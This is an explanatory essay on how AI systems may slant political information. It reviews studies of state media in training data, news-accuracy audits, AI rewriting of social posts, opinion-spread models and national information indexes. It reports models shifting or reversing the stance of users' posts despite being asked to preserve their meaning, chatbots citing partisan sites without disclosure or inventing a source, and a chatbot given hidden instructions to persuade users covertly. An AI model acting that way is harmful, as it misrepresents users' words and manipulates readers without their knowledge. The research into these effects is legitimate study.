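Only the third study shows that state media in training data changes answers. The researchers chose the extra training text and compared the model's answers before and after, so the text must have caused the difference. However, they tested one fairly old open model that was trained on the state media last. In their own account, Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they warn that recently added documents tend to have more influence. The effect would presumably be much smaller in a commercial model trained on the same 6,400 documents among billions of others.

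The first two studies are descriptive. They show that the text was available and that models had probably learned some of it. The argument depends on both findings, but neither shows any effect on answers about politics.

The fourth and fifth studies establish a different cause. The researchers changed only the language of the question, so language caused the difference in the answers. They couldn't change the commercial models' training data, so the reason for the effect remains an inference. One plausible reason is state media in that data. Another, which could also be true, is that a model responds to a question in Chinese as a sign that the user is Chinese and adapts its answer, much as the models tested by Törnberg and Schimmel did when users stated their politics.

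The sixth study is correlational. Its comparison of two languages about the same government is a good design, because a government that is popular everywhere should get favourable answers in both. The small differences for countries with a free press also make it unlikely that models simply write more kindly in languages other than English. But countries with little press freedom may differ in other ways that matter, such as how much text exists in their language, or how openly people criticise the government online for fear of punishment. (The last of these is still a form of state control, though it works through private citizens and not the media.)

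A difference between the answers in two languages also can't show which answer is slanted. English-language text about China or Iran has a perspective too, and the English answer is only a point of comparison, as Wikipedia was in the experiments on historical events.

Together, the studies make a good case that state-controlled media contributes to slant in commercial models, but they can't show how much. The models in the *Nature* paper were largely out of use by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated their analyses with newer ones, including GPT-5.5, and found the same relationship with press freedom across 38 countries. They have no evidence that any government set out to influence language models in this way, but *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) reports their concern that governments may try to in future.

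### Accuracy and sourcing are not the same as framing

The largest tests of AI answers about the news check whether the facts are right and whether the cited sources support them. An answer can pass both checks and still be slanted. Summary B of the Eastmere strike would do so if it linked each sentence to a local newspaper report. An answer that gave the wrong month for the strike would fail on accuracy without favouring either side.

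For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put 30 news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

| Type of significant issue | Share of answers | Relation to framing |
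|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | None directly |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | None directly |
| Missing context | 14% | Close to omission |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | Can make a one-sided view look settled |
| Opinions or value judgements added to a broadcaster's content | 6% of answers that referred to it | Close to loaded wording |

Gemini raised the headline figure considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with about 35% for the other three assistants combined. The broadcasters also began each question with a request to use their own content where possible. Few users do that, and it may have encouraged assistants to credit a broadcaster with claims it hadn't made. The journalists were judging how assistants treated their own organisations' work, and their standards probably varied, since the share of answers with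 significant issues ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another.

A few of the report's examples involve framing. ChatGPT's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT was that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 "analyzed" extreme weather events in 2024, or about 11%. The source had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29 of them, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. Leaving out the 29 made the evidence look weaker than it was. Copilot drew on an article about a radio debate and gave only one side's view. It also had the highest rate of missing context, 23%, which the Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed to its short answers.

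These problems don't add up to a measure of slant, because the journalists didn't record which side an omission or an added judgement favoured.

The BBC's results had already improved by mid-2025, with significant issues in 37% of answers, down from 51% in its first round of tests, published in February 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a newer study by Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% combines three kinds of failure, so it isn't the share of slanted answers, and it isn't comparable with the EBU's 45%.

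### Citing partisan sites without saying so

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether chatbots cite websites that look like independent local newspapers but belong to political networks. A left-leaning publisher runs one such site, The Alaska Independent, and another, The Alaska Navigator, belongs to a group aligned with the Republicans. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard collected 168 answers from seven chatbots, using election prompts that involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind.

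The chatbots cited at least one partisan site in 48.2% of their answers, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The text of 7.7% of the answers named a partisan site and no other source. Each chatbot gave 24 answers, and the share citing a partisan site ranged from 29.2% for Grok (7 answers) to 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 answers). The difference between Grok and ChatGPT is probably real, but the order of the chatbots between them could easily be due to chance.

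The prompts involved stories from these sites, so the 48.2% doesn't measure how often chatbots cite them when answering ordinary election questions. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often in that period, which could explain the difference without any political bias in the models.

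A chatbot's answer is more likely to be slanted when it draws on a partisan source, particularly when it relies on one site. The answer isn't always slanted, since the chatbot may take only a date or a candidate's name from the source. But readers of the answer also miss a warning they would have had on the site itself, if they had known who owned it. Waight and colleagues raise a similar concern about state media, whose claims can reappear in a chatbot's answer without any sign of where they came from.

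NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this result because it sells reliability ratings, which its $4.95-a-month browser extension displays inside ChatGPT and Gemini. NewsGuard's own analysts wrote up the audit for *POLITICO*, and nobody has independently repeated it.

### Chatbots against foreign falsehoods

Chatbots did better at resisting false stories. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test responses to 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Each narrative had one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, and NPR put them to four search engines.

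The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. By this standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often than the links but still debunked most of the stories overall. Google's summaries usually debunked the stories, while Bing's mostly failed. Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the questions.

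The comparison favors search engines in one respect, because a results page passed if it had a single good link, even one near the bottom that few people would have clicked. This makes the chatbots' better result more impressive. However, Google objected that such questions are rare, and 15 narratives are a small sample of what foreign governments publish.

Some answers fell between success and failure. In response to one question, Meta AI repeated a false claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, and attributed it to a French magazine that had never published it. The answer mentioned in its sixth paragraph that Meta AI couldn't find official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as debunking the claim. With such answers, a test of accuracy comes close to a test of framing, because the doubt was included but its late position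 left most of the emphasis on the false story.

NPR asked all of its questions in English. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models write more favourably about the Chinese, Russian and North Korean governments in those countries' languages, so chatbots may be least likely to repeat these governments' stories in English. Someone who asks in Russian about the monastery could get a different answer, but NPR's test didn't measure the difference.

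## How small shifts could spread through a population

A shift of a tenth of a point in one reader's opinion of strikes does little harm. To harm society, such shifts would have to add up, either because people pass them on to each other or because the same people's opinions shift repeatedly. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models the first possibility, using a social network in which an AI system alters the opinions users express to each other.

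### The model

Every person has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). In each round, everyone updates it:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t)).

xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion after t rounds, and xᵢ(0) is their starting opinion. Their stubbornness λᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they keep giving to that starting opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of their attention that goes to person j, and each person's shares add up to 1. The function f describes what the AI does to an opinion on its way to other people, for instance when it polishes a post. Without AI, f(x) = x, and this is a standard model that the sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

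In the simplest version,

f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν,

where ν is the "neutral point", the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and m, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the original opinion keeps. Opinions then settle at an equilibrium, where another round changes nothing:

x̃ = (I − mC)⁻¹ [Λ x(0) + (1 − m) ν (I − Λ) **1**], with C = (I − Λ) W.

In this equation, x̃ is the list of everyone's final opinions, x(0) is the list of their starting opinions, W is the table of attention shares, and Λ is a matrix with each person's stubbornness on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. I is the identity matrix, **1** is a list of ones, and ⁻¹ marks a matrix inverse.

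The average is easier to calculate if everyone is equally stubborn and receives as much attention in total as they give. The AI then moves the average final opinion by

shift = B × (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ)), with B = (1 − m)(ν − x̄(0)),

where x̄(0) is the average starting opinion. B is the one-off bias, the average change that the AI would make by editing everyone's starting opinion once.

### Three people and a small bias

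Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara discuss whether the Eastmere strike was justified. They start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, divide their attention equally between the other two, and have a stubbornness of 0.2. Without AI, Ana's opinion after one round is

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.56.

Now let an AI edit every message with m = 0.9 and ν = 1, so that f(x) = 0.9x + 0.1. Ben's 0.5 reaches Ana as 0.55 and Cara's 0.8 as 0.82. Ana's opinion becomes

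0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.55 + 0.82)/2 = 0.588.

| | Start | Round 1, no AI | Round 1, with AI | Equilibrium, no AI | Equilibrium, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.200 | 0.560 | 0.588 | 0.457 | 0.599 |
| Ben | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.540 | 0.500 | 0.643 |
| Cara | 0.800 | 0.440 | 0.492 | 0.543 | 0.687 |
| Average | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.540 | 0.500 | 0.643 |

The one-off bias is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, but the average ends up 0.143 higher, almost three times as much. The bias grows because Ana reads a tilted version of Ben's opinion, which has already shifted because Ben read tilted versions of hers and Cara's.

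This amplification depends heavily on stubbornness. If all three had a stubbornness of 0.5, the average would rise by only 0.045, less than the one-off bias. With no stubbornness, everyone would end up at the AI's neutral point, however weak its pull. If the AI stopped editing, the average would fall back towards 0.5, losing about half of the shift in three rounds. A round has no set length in the model, so it could be a day or a year.

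### How far models tilt the posts they rewrite

To measure f, Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to turn an argument into a social media post or improve an existing post, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Five classifiers scored the texts before and after the models rewrote them.

Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted the stance of existing posts on all six topics tested, towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Posts about both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump became more favourable, so a liberal slant alone doesn't explain the shift. Part of it may come from a tendency to make posts sound more positive, though that wouldn't explain why texts about the death penalty moved against it.

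Some rewrites even changed sides:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against → in favour | Gemma 3 12B, in favour → against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna, in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
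| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Llama 3.1 8B turned a post with the hashtag "AbortionIsMurder" into one with the hashtag "ProChoice". Few users would publish that, so the main analysis leaves out rewrites that reversed a post's stance. The classifiers also make mistakes. They correctly classified 82% of the human-written posts on feminism, and no human readers checked the rewritten ones.

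### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues then used the bias they had measured in Gemma in simulations on parts of the Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus networks. The Twitter network has 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links. When 60% of users let the AI edit all their posts, the average opinion on abortion moved in the direction of the AI's bias by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

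Only the links between users are real; the researchers generated the users' opinions and stubbornness at random around chosen values, and those values largely determine the result. In the simple formula above, amplification cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ. This limit is 2.3 at a stubbornness of 0.3, the value in the study's main examples, and a factor of 8.9 would require a stubbornness of about 0.1. The limit doesn't strictly apply to the simulations, which used more complicated networks and a curved f, but the largest figure probably describes people who keep very little of their original view.

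In an extended version of the model, people become less stubborn when others disagree with them, and use AI less when they hold strong opinions. Opinions still moved towards the AI's bias, and moved further when stubbornness was less flexible. This is hard to reconcile with the main result that less stubborn people move more, and the paper doesn't explain it.

The network also stays fixed, although AI could change who talks to whom. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) argues that AI could make networks less divided by opinion.

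### One instruction behind a button on X

Tsirtsis and colleagues use LinkedIn's post-rewriting feature, which LinkedIn has since withdrawn, as a leading example. X's "Explain this post" button, which asks Grok for context on another user's post, biases what people read rather than what they write. The researchers reproduced the button using X's published instructions and ran it five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from 2016. Each run produced three claims, and GPT-5.4 sorted the resulting 1,170 claims by stance.

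For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. The estimated gap in support was 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

Pro-life posts might have made claims that were easier to support. To find the cause, the researchers retested the same posts, removing X's four guidelines one at a time. The guideline to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" accounted for about 20 points of the gap. Without it, the gap was not statistically significant. The University of Oxford (2026) describes this as a small platform decision shaping public discourse, but the audit measured only Grok's text, not whether the explanations changed readers' views. It also covered only one topic and used old posts.

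### Text passed from model to model

AI systems also pass text to each other before anyone reads it, as when one model condenses a news report and another rewrites the summary. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, simulated this with a game of telephone. They told Gemini 3.0 Flash to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent, then gave its output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and so on 100 times.

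In one test, a 195-word news article shrank to about 50 words, and 34% of its 26 tracked details survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Hedges, quotations and percentages had half-lives of one to three steps, so even a short chain would remove many of them. People who read the final version answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for readers of the original. The two groups did not differ significantly in their support for the library project described in the article.

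Another test used a text with two arguments for and two against a university hosting a controversial speaker. About 200 people read either the original or a version that had been through the chain.

| Readers' rating | Original | After the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The text presented both sides fairly (1–7) | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Confidence in their own position (1–7) | 5.31 | 4.61 |
| Importance of safety (1–5) | 4.00 | 4.43 |
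| Support for hosting the speaker (1–7) | 4.84 | 4.71 (not significant) |

Ghafouri and Ferrara's own measurements contradict their statement that the two versions presented identical arguments. Across this topic and a second one, housing, only 25% of the key terms from the stronger arguments and 14% of those from the weaker ones remained in the final text, so readers who found it less balanced were probably right.

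The result for support is weaker evidence than it looks because there were so few readers. The data are compatible with anything from a drop of about half a point to a rise of about a quarter of a point, so an effect as small as that of GPT-4o's default history summaries could easily go unnoticed.

Across the two topics, arguments for and against a policy survived about equally well (19% and 20% of key terms). A long chain can therefore remove a great deal of content without favouring a side, whereas the network model assumes that every edit pulls in the same direction. However, ten texts about artificial sweeteners that began anywhere from very hesitant to absolutely certain all converged in the chains on a similar, moderate level of confidence, much as opinions in the model move towards the neutral point.

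### Do the effects fade?

Several studies have measured how persuasive effects fade, though mostly after persuasive conversations, which have much larger effects than a framed summary. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 2,782 people answered again five to ten months after talking to an AI or human persuader. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat affected warmth towards the other party, but most of the effect disappeared within a week.

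*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) includes the closest test of framing. Paid participants discussed social media with a chatbot that gave either a positive or a balanced account of it. The positive account moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that effect (0.101) remained three weeks later.

Given these results, a single slanted summary probably has little influence after a year. None of these studies followed up with readers of accurate but slanted accounts of events, so the rate at which the influence of such accounts fades is an assumption.

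### Does repeated exposure add up?

Effects that fade can still accumulate if exposures are frequent enough. If each exposure adds a shift e, and a fraction r of the existing shift remains at the next exposure, the total approaches e/(1 − r). Suppose each summary has the same effect as GPT-4o's default summaries (d = 0.14) and 40% of a shift remains after a month. One summary a month would then bring the total to 0.23, and one a week would bring it to about 0.7. A shift of 0.7 would be a large social effect, but this figure assumes that later summaries have as much effect as the first.

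The main experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that hidden persuasion over many weeks may change attitudes very little. After four weeks of getting used to a chatbot, 3,160 US voters used it for another eight. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation.

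The effect did not clearly grow over the weeks. The third of people whose earlier chats offered the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest openings, but their views shifted no more. These averages are low because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics, 40% of the group never encountered the argument. The group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

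The study is strong evidence against the idea that a company could easily change minds by slipping an opinion into unrelated chats. It is weaker evidence about latent bias, because someone who asks what happened in the Eastmere strike receives the slant in the answer itself. The study also can't show what fifty slanted summaries would do, because participants saw an average of only one or two passing remarks over eight weeks. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude concern politics, public policy or social issues, so heavy exposure may be uncommon, but some people ask such questions every day.

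### Do rival sources cancel out?

In the three-person network, the average would stay at 0.5 if half of all messages went through a second AI that pulled equally hard towards 0. If the second AI handled only a quarter of the messages, half of the shift would remain. The two AIs therefore cancel out only if they pull with similar strength and handle similar shares of the messages. The same people must also encounter both, because if each side chose the AI it agreed with, the average could stay the same while the two sides moved apart.

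People don't necessarily give rival frames equal weight either. Ghafouri and Ferrara cite research by Druckman and Dennis Chong in which a strong argument heard once could outweigh a weak one heard repeatedly. None of these studies gave people opposing slants from different AI systems over several weeks, so the claim that opposing slants cancel out is also an assumption.

Having many models to choose from helps less if they share the same biases. Suppose that ten equally popular models have biases of similar typical size, and that ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The typical size of their average bias, as a share of one model's, is

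√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/10).

If ten models have independent biases (ρ = 0), the typical bias of their average is 32% as large as a single model's, so most of the bias cancels out. With ρ = 0.8, it is 91% as large, so the ten models are hardly better than one.

The tests of rewritten posts suggest that the correlation is substantial. All nine language models changed texts from against to in favour more often than the reverse on abortion, feminism, climate change and gun control, and all nine did the opposite on the death penalty. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest overlapping training data as a possible reason. Shared bias in texts has therefore been measured, at least for these language models and tasks, but its effect on the opinions of a whole population is still a prediction of the model. Platforms can also slant texts against the language models' shared direction, as X's guideline did on abortion,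 but then everyone who presses the same button gets the same slant.

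## Indexes of national information environments

The prediction that shared bias in AI text could shift a whole population's opinions is hard to check. A researcher would need to compare how well informed a country's people were before AI systems became common with how well informed they are now, and there is no agreed measure of that. Several organisations score countries on related qualities, such as resilience to disinformation, but most of these scores would not reflect a change in framing.

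### Three related concepts

Information integrity is the broadest concept in use. The United Nations' *From Principles to Practice* (2025) defines it as an information ecosystem in which everyone has access to reliable and accurate information, so that they can take part in public life, make informed decisions and exercise their rights. The threats it lists include the malicious use of AI, the decline of independent journalism, disinformation and hate speech. Information integrity is much broader than epistemic integrity, since a harassment campaign can damage it without making anyone's beliefs less accurate. The definition also focuses on what information is available, whereas epistemic integrity concerns the beliefs people end up with. For example, Eastmere's newspapers could print every fact about the strike while most residents read only Summary B.

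The OECD's definition, which the Council of Europe's *Strengthening societal resilience to disinformation in Europe* quotes, adds that people should encounter "plural and diverse ideas". This makes the definition more relevant to framing, since an information environment with only one-sided accounts would not meet it.

*The World Has A New Answer To Disinformation* (2026), from the Nordic media observatory NORDIS, describes information integrity as a guiding principle from the UN to the EU. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Information Integrity* (2026) divides it into four layers: creation, consumption, design and distribution, and ecosystem incentives. Such a broad concept gives governments, platforms and newspapers a common goal, but it is hard to quantify.

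Epistemic vulnerability is a narrower concept, which the political scientist Julien Labarre uses to describe a loss of the authority and value that people give to political information. He deliberately looks beyond falsehoods, and expects the loss to appear as distrust of the news media, a sense of being surrounded by falsehoods, and difficulty telling what is true. These are states of mind, and how confused or confident people feel may not match how accurate their beliefs are.

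Resilience to disinformation is a society's capacity to withstand false stories. EUISS, the EU's security studies institute, locates it at three levels: society and the state, the political information environment, and the individual. The Council of Europe defines disinformation as information that is "false and deliberately created to harm", which excludes both Eastmere summaries. A resilient society isn't necessarily well informed, because the people of a well-protected country under heavy attack may hold more false beliefs than those of a poorly protected country that nobody targets.

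### How proxies become a ranking

An index maker chooses the dimensions a quality seems to depend on and finds a proxy for each. Open Society Institute – Sofia's *The Media Literacy Index 2026* (2026) uses this method to rank 41 European countries by their potential for resilience to disinformation.

| Dimension | Indicators and weights |
|---|---|
| Media freedom (40%) | Press freedom scores from Freedom House (20%) and Reporters Without Borders (20%) |
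| Education (45%) | PISA tests of 15-year-olds in reading (30%), science (5%) and mathematics (5%); enrolment in tertiary education (5%) |
| Trust (10%) | Trust in other people |
| Participation (5%) | UN index of online political participation |

Because the indicators come in different units, the institute converts them to standardised scores, which express how far a country is from the average, and puts the results on a scale from 0 to 100. The total is then a weighted sum,

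score = Σ wₖsₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of indicator k and sₖ is the country's rescaled score on it.

Denmark, Finland, Ireland and the Netherlands all scored 71, and Kosovo came last with 16. The institute still ranks the top four from first to fourth, using differences that disappear when the scores are rounded. Because of these differences, Finland lost the first place it had held since 2017. The institute says that the index measures predictors of media literacy rather than media literacy itself. Inferring a country's resilience from its PISA scores therefore takes two steps, from reading skill to media literacy and from media literacy to resilience.

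Other indexes draw on different material, so two indexes can disagree about a country without either containing a mistake. IREX's *Vibrant Information Barometer 2023* (2023) relies on panels of local professionals in each country. *Standing Firm?* (Choo and Solis, 2023) scores 17 European and Eurasian countries from 2010 to 2020 on how well their media could resist malign foreign influence.

The weights matter as much as the data. Take two invented countries: Arvenia, which has a free press and weak schools, and Belmark, which has the reverse. An index maker rescales three indicators so that the lowest value in any country becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100:

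s = 100 × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

| Indicator | Lowest and highest in any country | Arvenia | Belmark | Arvenia, rescaled | Belmark, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press freedom | 40 and 90 | 85 | 60 | 90 | 40 |
| Reading test | 400 and 520 | 436 | 496 | 30 | 80 |
| Trust in news | 20% and 70% | 45% | 50% | 50 | 60 |

With weights of 50% for press freedom, 30% for reading and 20% for trust, Arvenia wins:

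- Arvenia: 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 64
- Belmark: 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 56

If the index maker swaps the weights of press freedom and reading, Arvenia drops to 52 and Belmark rises to 64, although nothing has changed in either country. With the weight of trust fixed at 20%, Belmark overtakes Arvenia when the weight of press freedom falls below 42%. No experiment can show that 45% is right and 40% is wrong, because choosing the weights is a judgement about what matters.

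Index makers also choose how to combine the scores. Adding them lets a strong score make up for a weak one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores after raising each to the power of its weight, penalises very low scores more heavily. With weights of 45%, 35% and 20%, Arvenia beats Belmark by 61 to 58 under addition, but Belmark wins by 55 to 54 under the geometric mean.

An index can even score a proxy in the wrong direction. The example counts trust in the news as a strength, as many researchers do. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* argues that in countries where democracy is eroding, trust in politically captured media that spread disinformation should count as lower resilience. If Belmark's government controls its newspapers, the 60 points for trust should count against the country.

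### The review of ten indexes

Scholars, think tanks, advocacy groups and technology companies have all developed indexes of national information environments. *Resilience and vulnerability to misinformation and disinformation in political information environments* (Esser, Solis, Chan and 12 colleagues, 2026) reviews ten of them for the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation in Zurich. It classifies the measures by type, compares the indexes and explains which suits which purpose.

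Most of the indexes rely on structural proxies such as press freedom scores, perceptual ones such as people's estimates of how often they see false news, or behavioural ones such as records of which news people watch. But structural conditions can stay the same while the content of the news changes, perceptions depend on what people notice, and viewing figures don't show what viewers came to believe.

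Esser and colleagues find that vulnerability and resilience give researchers a sound basis for comparing countries over time, and that several of the indexes complement each other. The main gap is that most indexes don't measure disinformation directly. They also differ in their assumptions, methods and the parts of the information environment they emphasise. Esser and colleagues conclude that the scores are "comparative diagnostics" and do not estimate how much disinformation exists. So Denmark's 71 points and Germany's 62 in the Media Literacy Index don't show that Danes see less false news than Germans do.

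The review advises caution with rankings and often recommends consulting several complementary measures. Using several helps only if they are really different. Two indexes that both include the Reporters Without Borders score will tend to agree for that reason alone, and any flaw in the score will affect both.

Measuring the prevalence of misinformation directly is possible but laborious. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) collected about 3.3 million posts on five topics from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain during October 2025. It drew random samples of 500 posts per platform and country, about 12,000 in total, with widely viewed posts more likely to be selected. Professional fact-checkers then examined the samples for misinformation. If they flagged 10% of a sample, the margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points, so small changes from one round to the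 next would be hard to detect.

### Labarre's index of epistemic vulnerability

Labarre's index uses people's perceptions as a proxy for the state of their country's information environment. It covers 20 Western democracies and combines three national averages: how often people think they encounter disinformation, how much they distrust the professional news media, and how hard they find it to tell facts from falsehoods, which Labarre calls disorientation. The data come from 36,775 respondents to one European and two American surveys, all conducted before ChatGPT existed.

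Hungary is the most vulnerable country, with a score of 3.92, followed by Greece with 3.82. The United States is fourth with 2.47, and Denmark is the second least vulnerable with −4.72. Vulnerability is generally low in Northern Europe, and high in Spain and much of Eastern Europe. The American and European answers come from different surveys, so differences in the questions could affect the US position.

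The three components are well correlated across countries (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, is 0.81). That supports combining them but doesn't establish what they measure, since general pessimism about public life could raise all three.

Labarre then used two regression models to test which features of a country are associated with a high score. Only one of the models combines left-wing and right-wing populism.

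| Feature of the country | Association with vulnerability | p-values |
|---|---|---|
| More partisan news media | Higher | 0.036 and 0.026 |
| More ideological polarisation | Higher | 0.040 and 0.034 |
| More political parties | Lower | 0.024 and 0.029 |
| Larger populist vote | Higher | 0.055 for all populists; 0.038 for left-wing populists alone |
| More viewing of public television | Lower | 0.094 and 0.069 |
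| More hostility between parties' supporters | None found | |

The models explain 76% and 77% of the variation between countries, but the small sample inflates these figures. With only 20 countries, six columns of random numbers would explain about 32% on average. Labarre calls the result for public television strong evidence because it appears in such a small sample, and it is statistically significant in many of his alternative models. But a small sample also makes estimates less stable, and p-values of 0.07 and 0.09 are weak evidence by the usual standard. He acknowledges that the data can't show causes. Partisan newspapers may make people distrustful, or distrustful people may prefer newspapers that take their side.

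The ranking agrees closely with one from a 2020 study of resilience to online disinformation (a rank correlation of 0.92), partly because both count trust in the news as a strength. But distrust might be sensible in a country such as Hungary, where the government has had great influence over the media. A Hungarian who stopped believing a government-controlled newspaper would still raise the country's vulnerability score.

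Perceived exposure has a similar problem, because people don't report false stories that they believe. A media literacy campaign that taught people to recognise false stories could therefore raise reported exposure and make a country look more vulnerable.

### Assessments that do not rank

Some methods avoid the problem of weights by not producing a total. *Assessing National Information Ecosystems* (Wanless, Lai and Hicks, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, proposes a set of baselines and compares them to the temperatures and water levels that climate scientists record. Researchers would measure the same things for decades to see what changed after a new technology or law arrived.

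The project reviewed 133 existing indices and consulted 33 researchers from 20 countries. The resulting framework has 16 factors, each of which had to be feasible to measure, repeatable, quantifiable and comparable across cultures:

- People: demographics and capacity, meaning skills such as literacy.
- Technologies: the devices people own, the services available, how much people use them, infrastructure and outages.
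- Outputs: advertising, content moderation, requests to platforms to remove content, surveillance, the media available, closures and mergers, news consumption, website visits and trends in news topics.

Wanless and colleagues want to compare countries, but they leave the weighting of the factors to later research and leave open what makes an ecosystem healthy. Collecting data first is sensible, since the same data can serve several competing theories of health. But much of the data doesn't exist. The OECD has tested adults' skills, for example, but few countries have taken part more than twice. The Carnegie Endowment's *Information Environment Project* says that few countries, if any, have a full picture of their information ecosystem. It may already be too late to establish a baseline from before AI arrived.

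The Council of Europe's method, called RESIST, is more of a tool for governments to examine themselves. It covers five policy areas (education, media, media literacy, youth and culture) in three tiers, which it keeps separate:

| Tier | Question | Who provides the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What structural conditions and risks does the country have? | Experts, from existing statistics |
| Institutions | Which laws, policies and bodies are in place? | National authorities, in one joint questionnaire |
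| Practice | How do these arrangements work in reality? | Civil society groups and practitioners |

The most informative result is the gap between the last two tiers. If Belmark's ministries gave the country's media policy 4 out of 5 and its journalists' associations gave it 2, an average of 3 would hide the disagreement. The Council of Europe would show both scores and treat the gap as a possible failure of implementation. The gap could also arise because ministries overrate their own work, or because the groups with complaints were the ones that replied.

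The method still scores each policy area within each tier, so some choices about weights remain. It also depends on the authorities being candid, and a government that has captured its media may not report that accurately. However, the Council of Europe has a good reason for not ranking countries. Some, particularly those near a hostile power, face far more disinformation than others, and a league table could make them look responsible for it.

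A single score is easier for journalists and voters to use, and may embarrass a government into acting, but separate measurements are better for detecting the effects of AI. If news consumption fell and reading skills improved in the same year, the single score could stay the same and hide both changes.

### Why experts' pessimism is weak evidence

There is no agreed measure of information environments, but one can survey the people who study them. IPIE's *Trust Under Threat* (2025) reports a survey of 438 researchers in 76 countries, 72% of whom expected the global information environment to get worse, up from 63% in 2024 and 54% in 2023. The question concerned the coming year, according to Sithole's *Rising alarm in the information environment*.

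The answers are forecasts of direction only, so the 72% would be the same whether the majority expected a slight decline or a collapse. No agreed measure exists, so nobody can check whether those who predicted a decline in 2023 and 2024 were right and use that record to decide whether to trust their forecasts.

The respondents may also differ from other experts. The response rate was 17%, which implies about 2,600 invitations. If half of those who didn't reply would have predicted a decline, the share among everyone invited would be about 54%. The year-on-year rise could also reflect changes in who answered, unless the same people took part each time.

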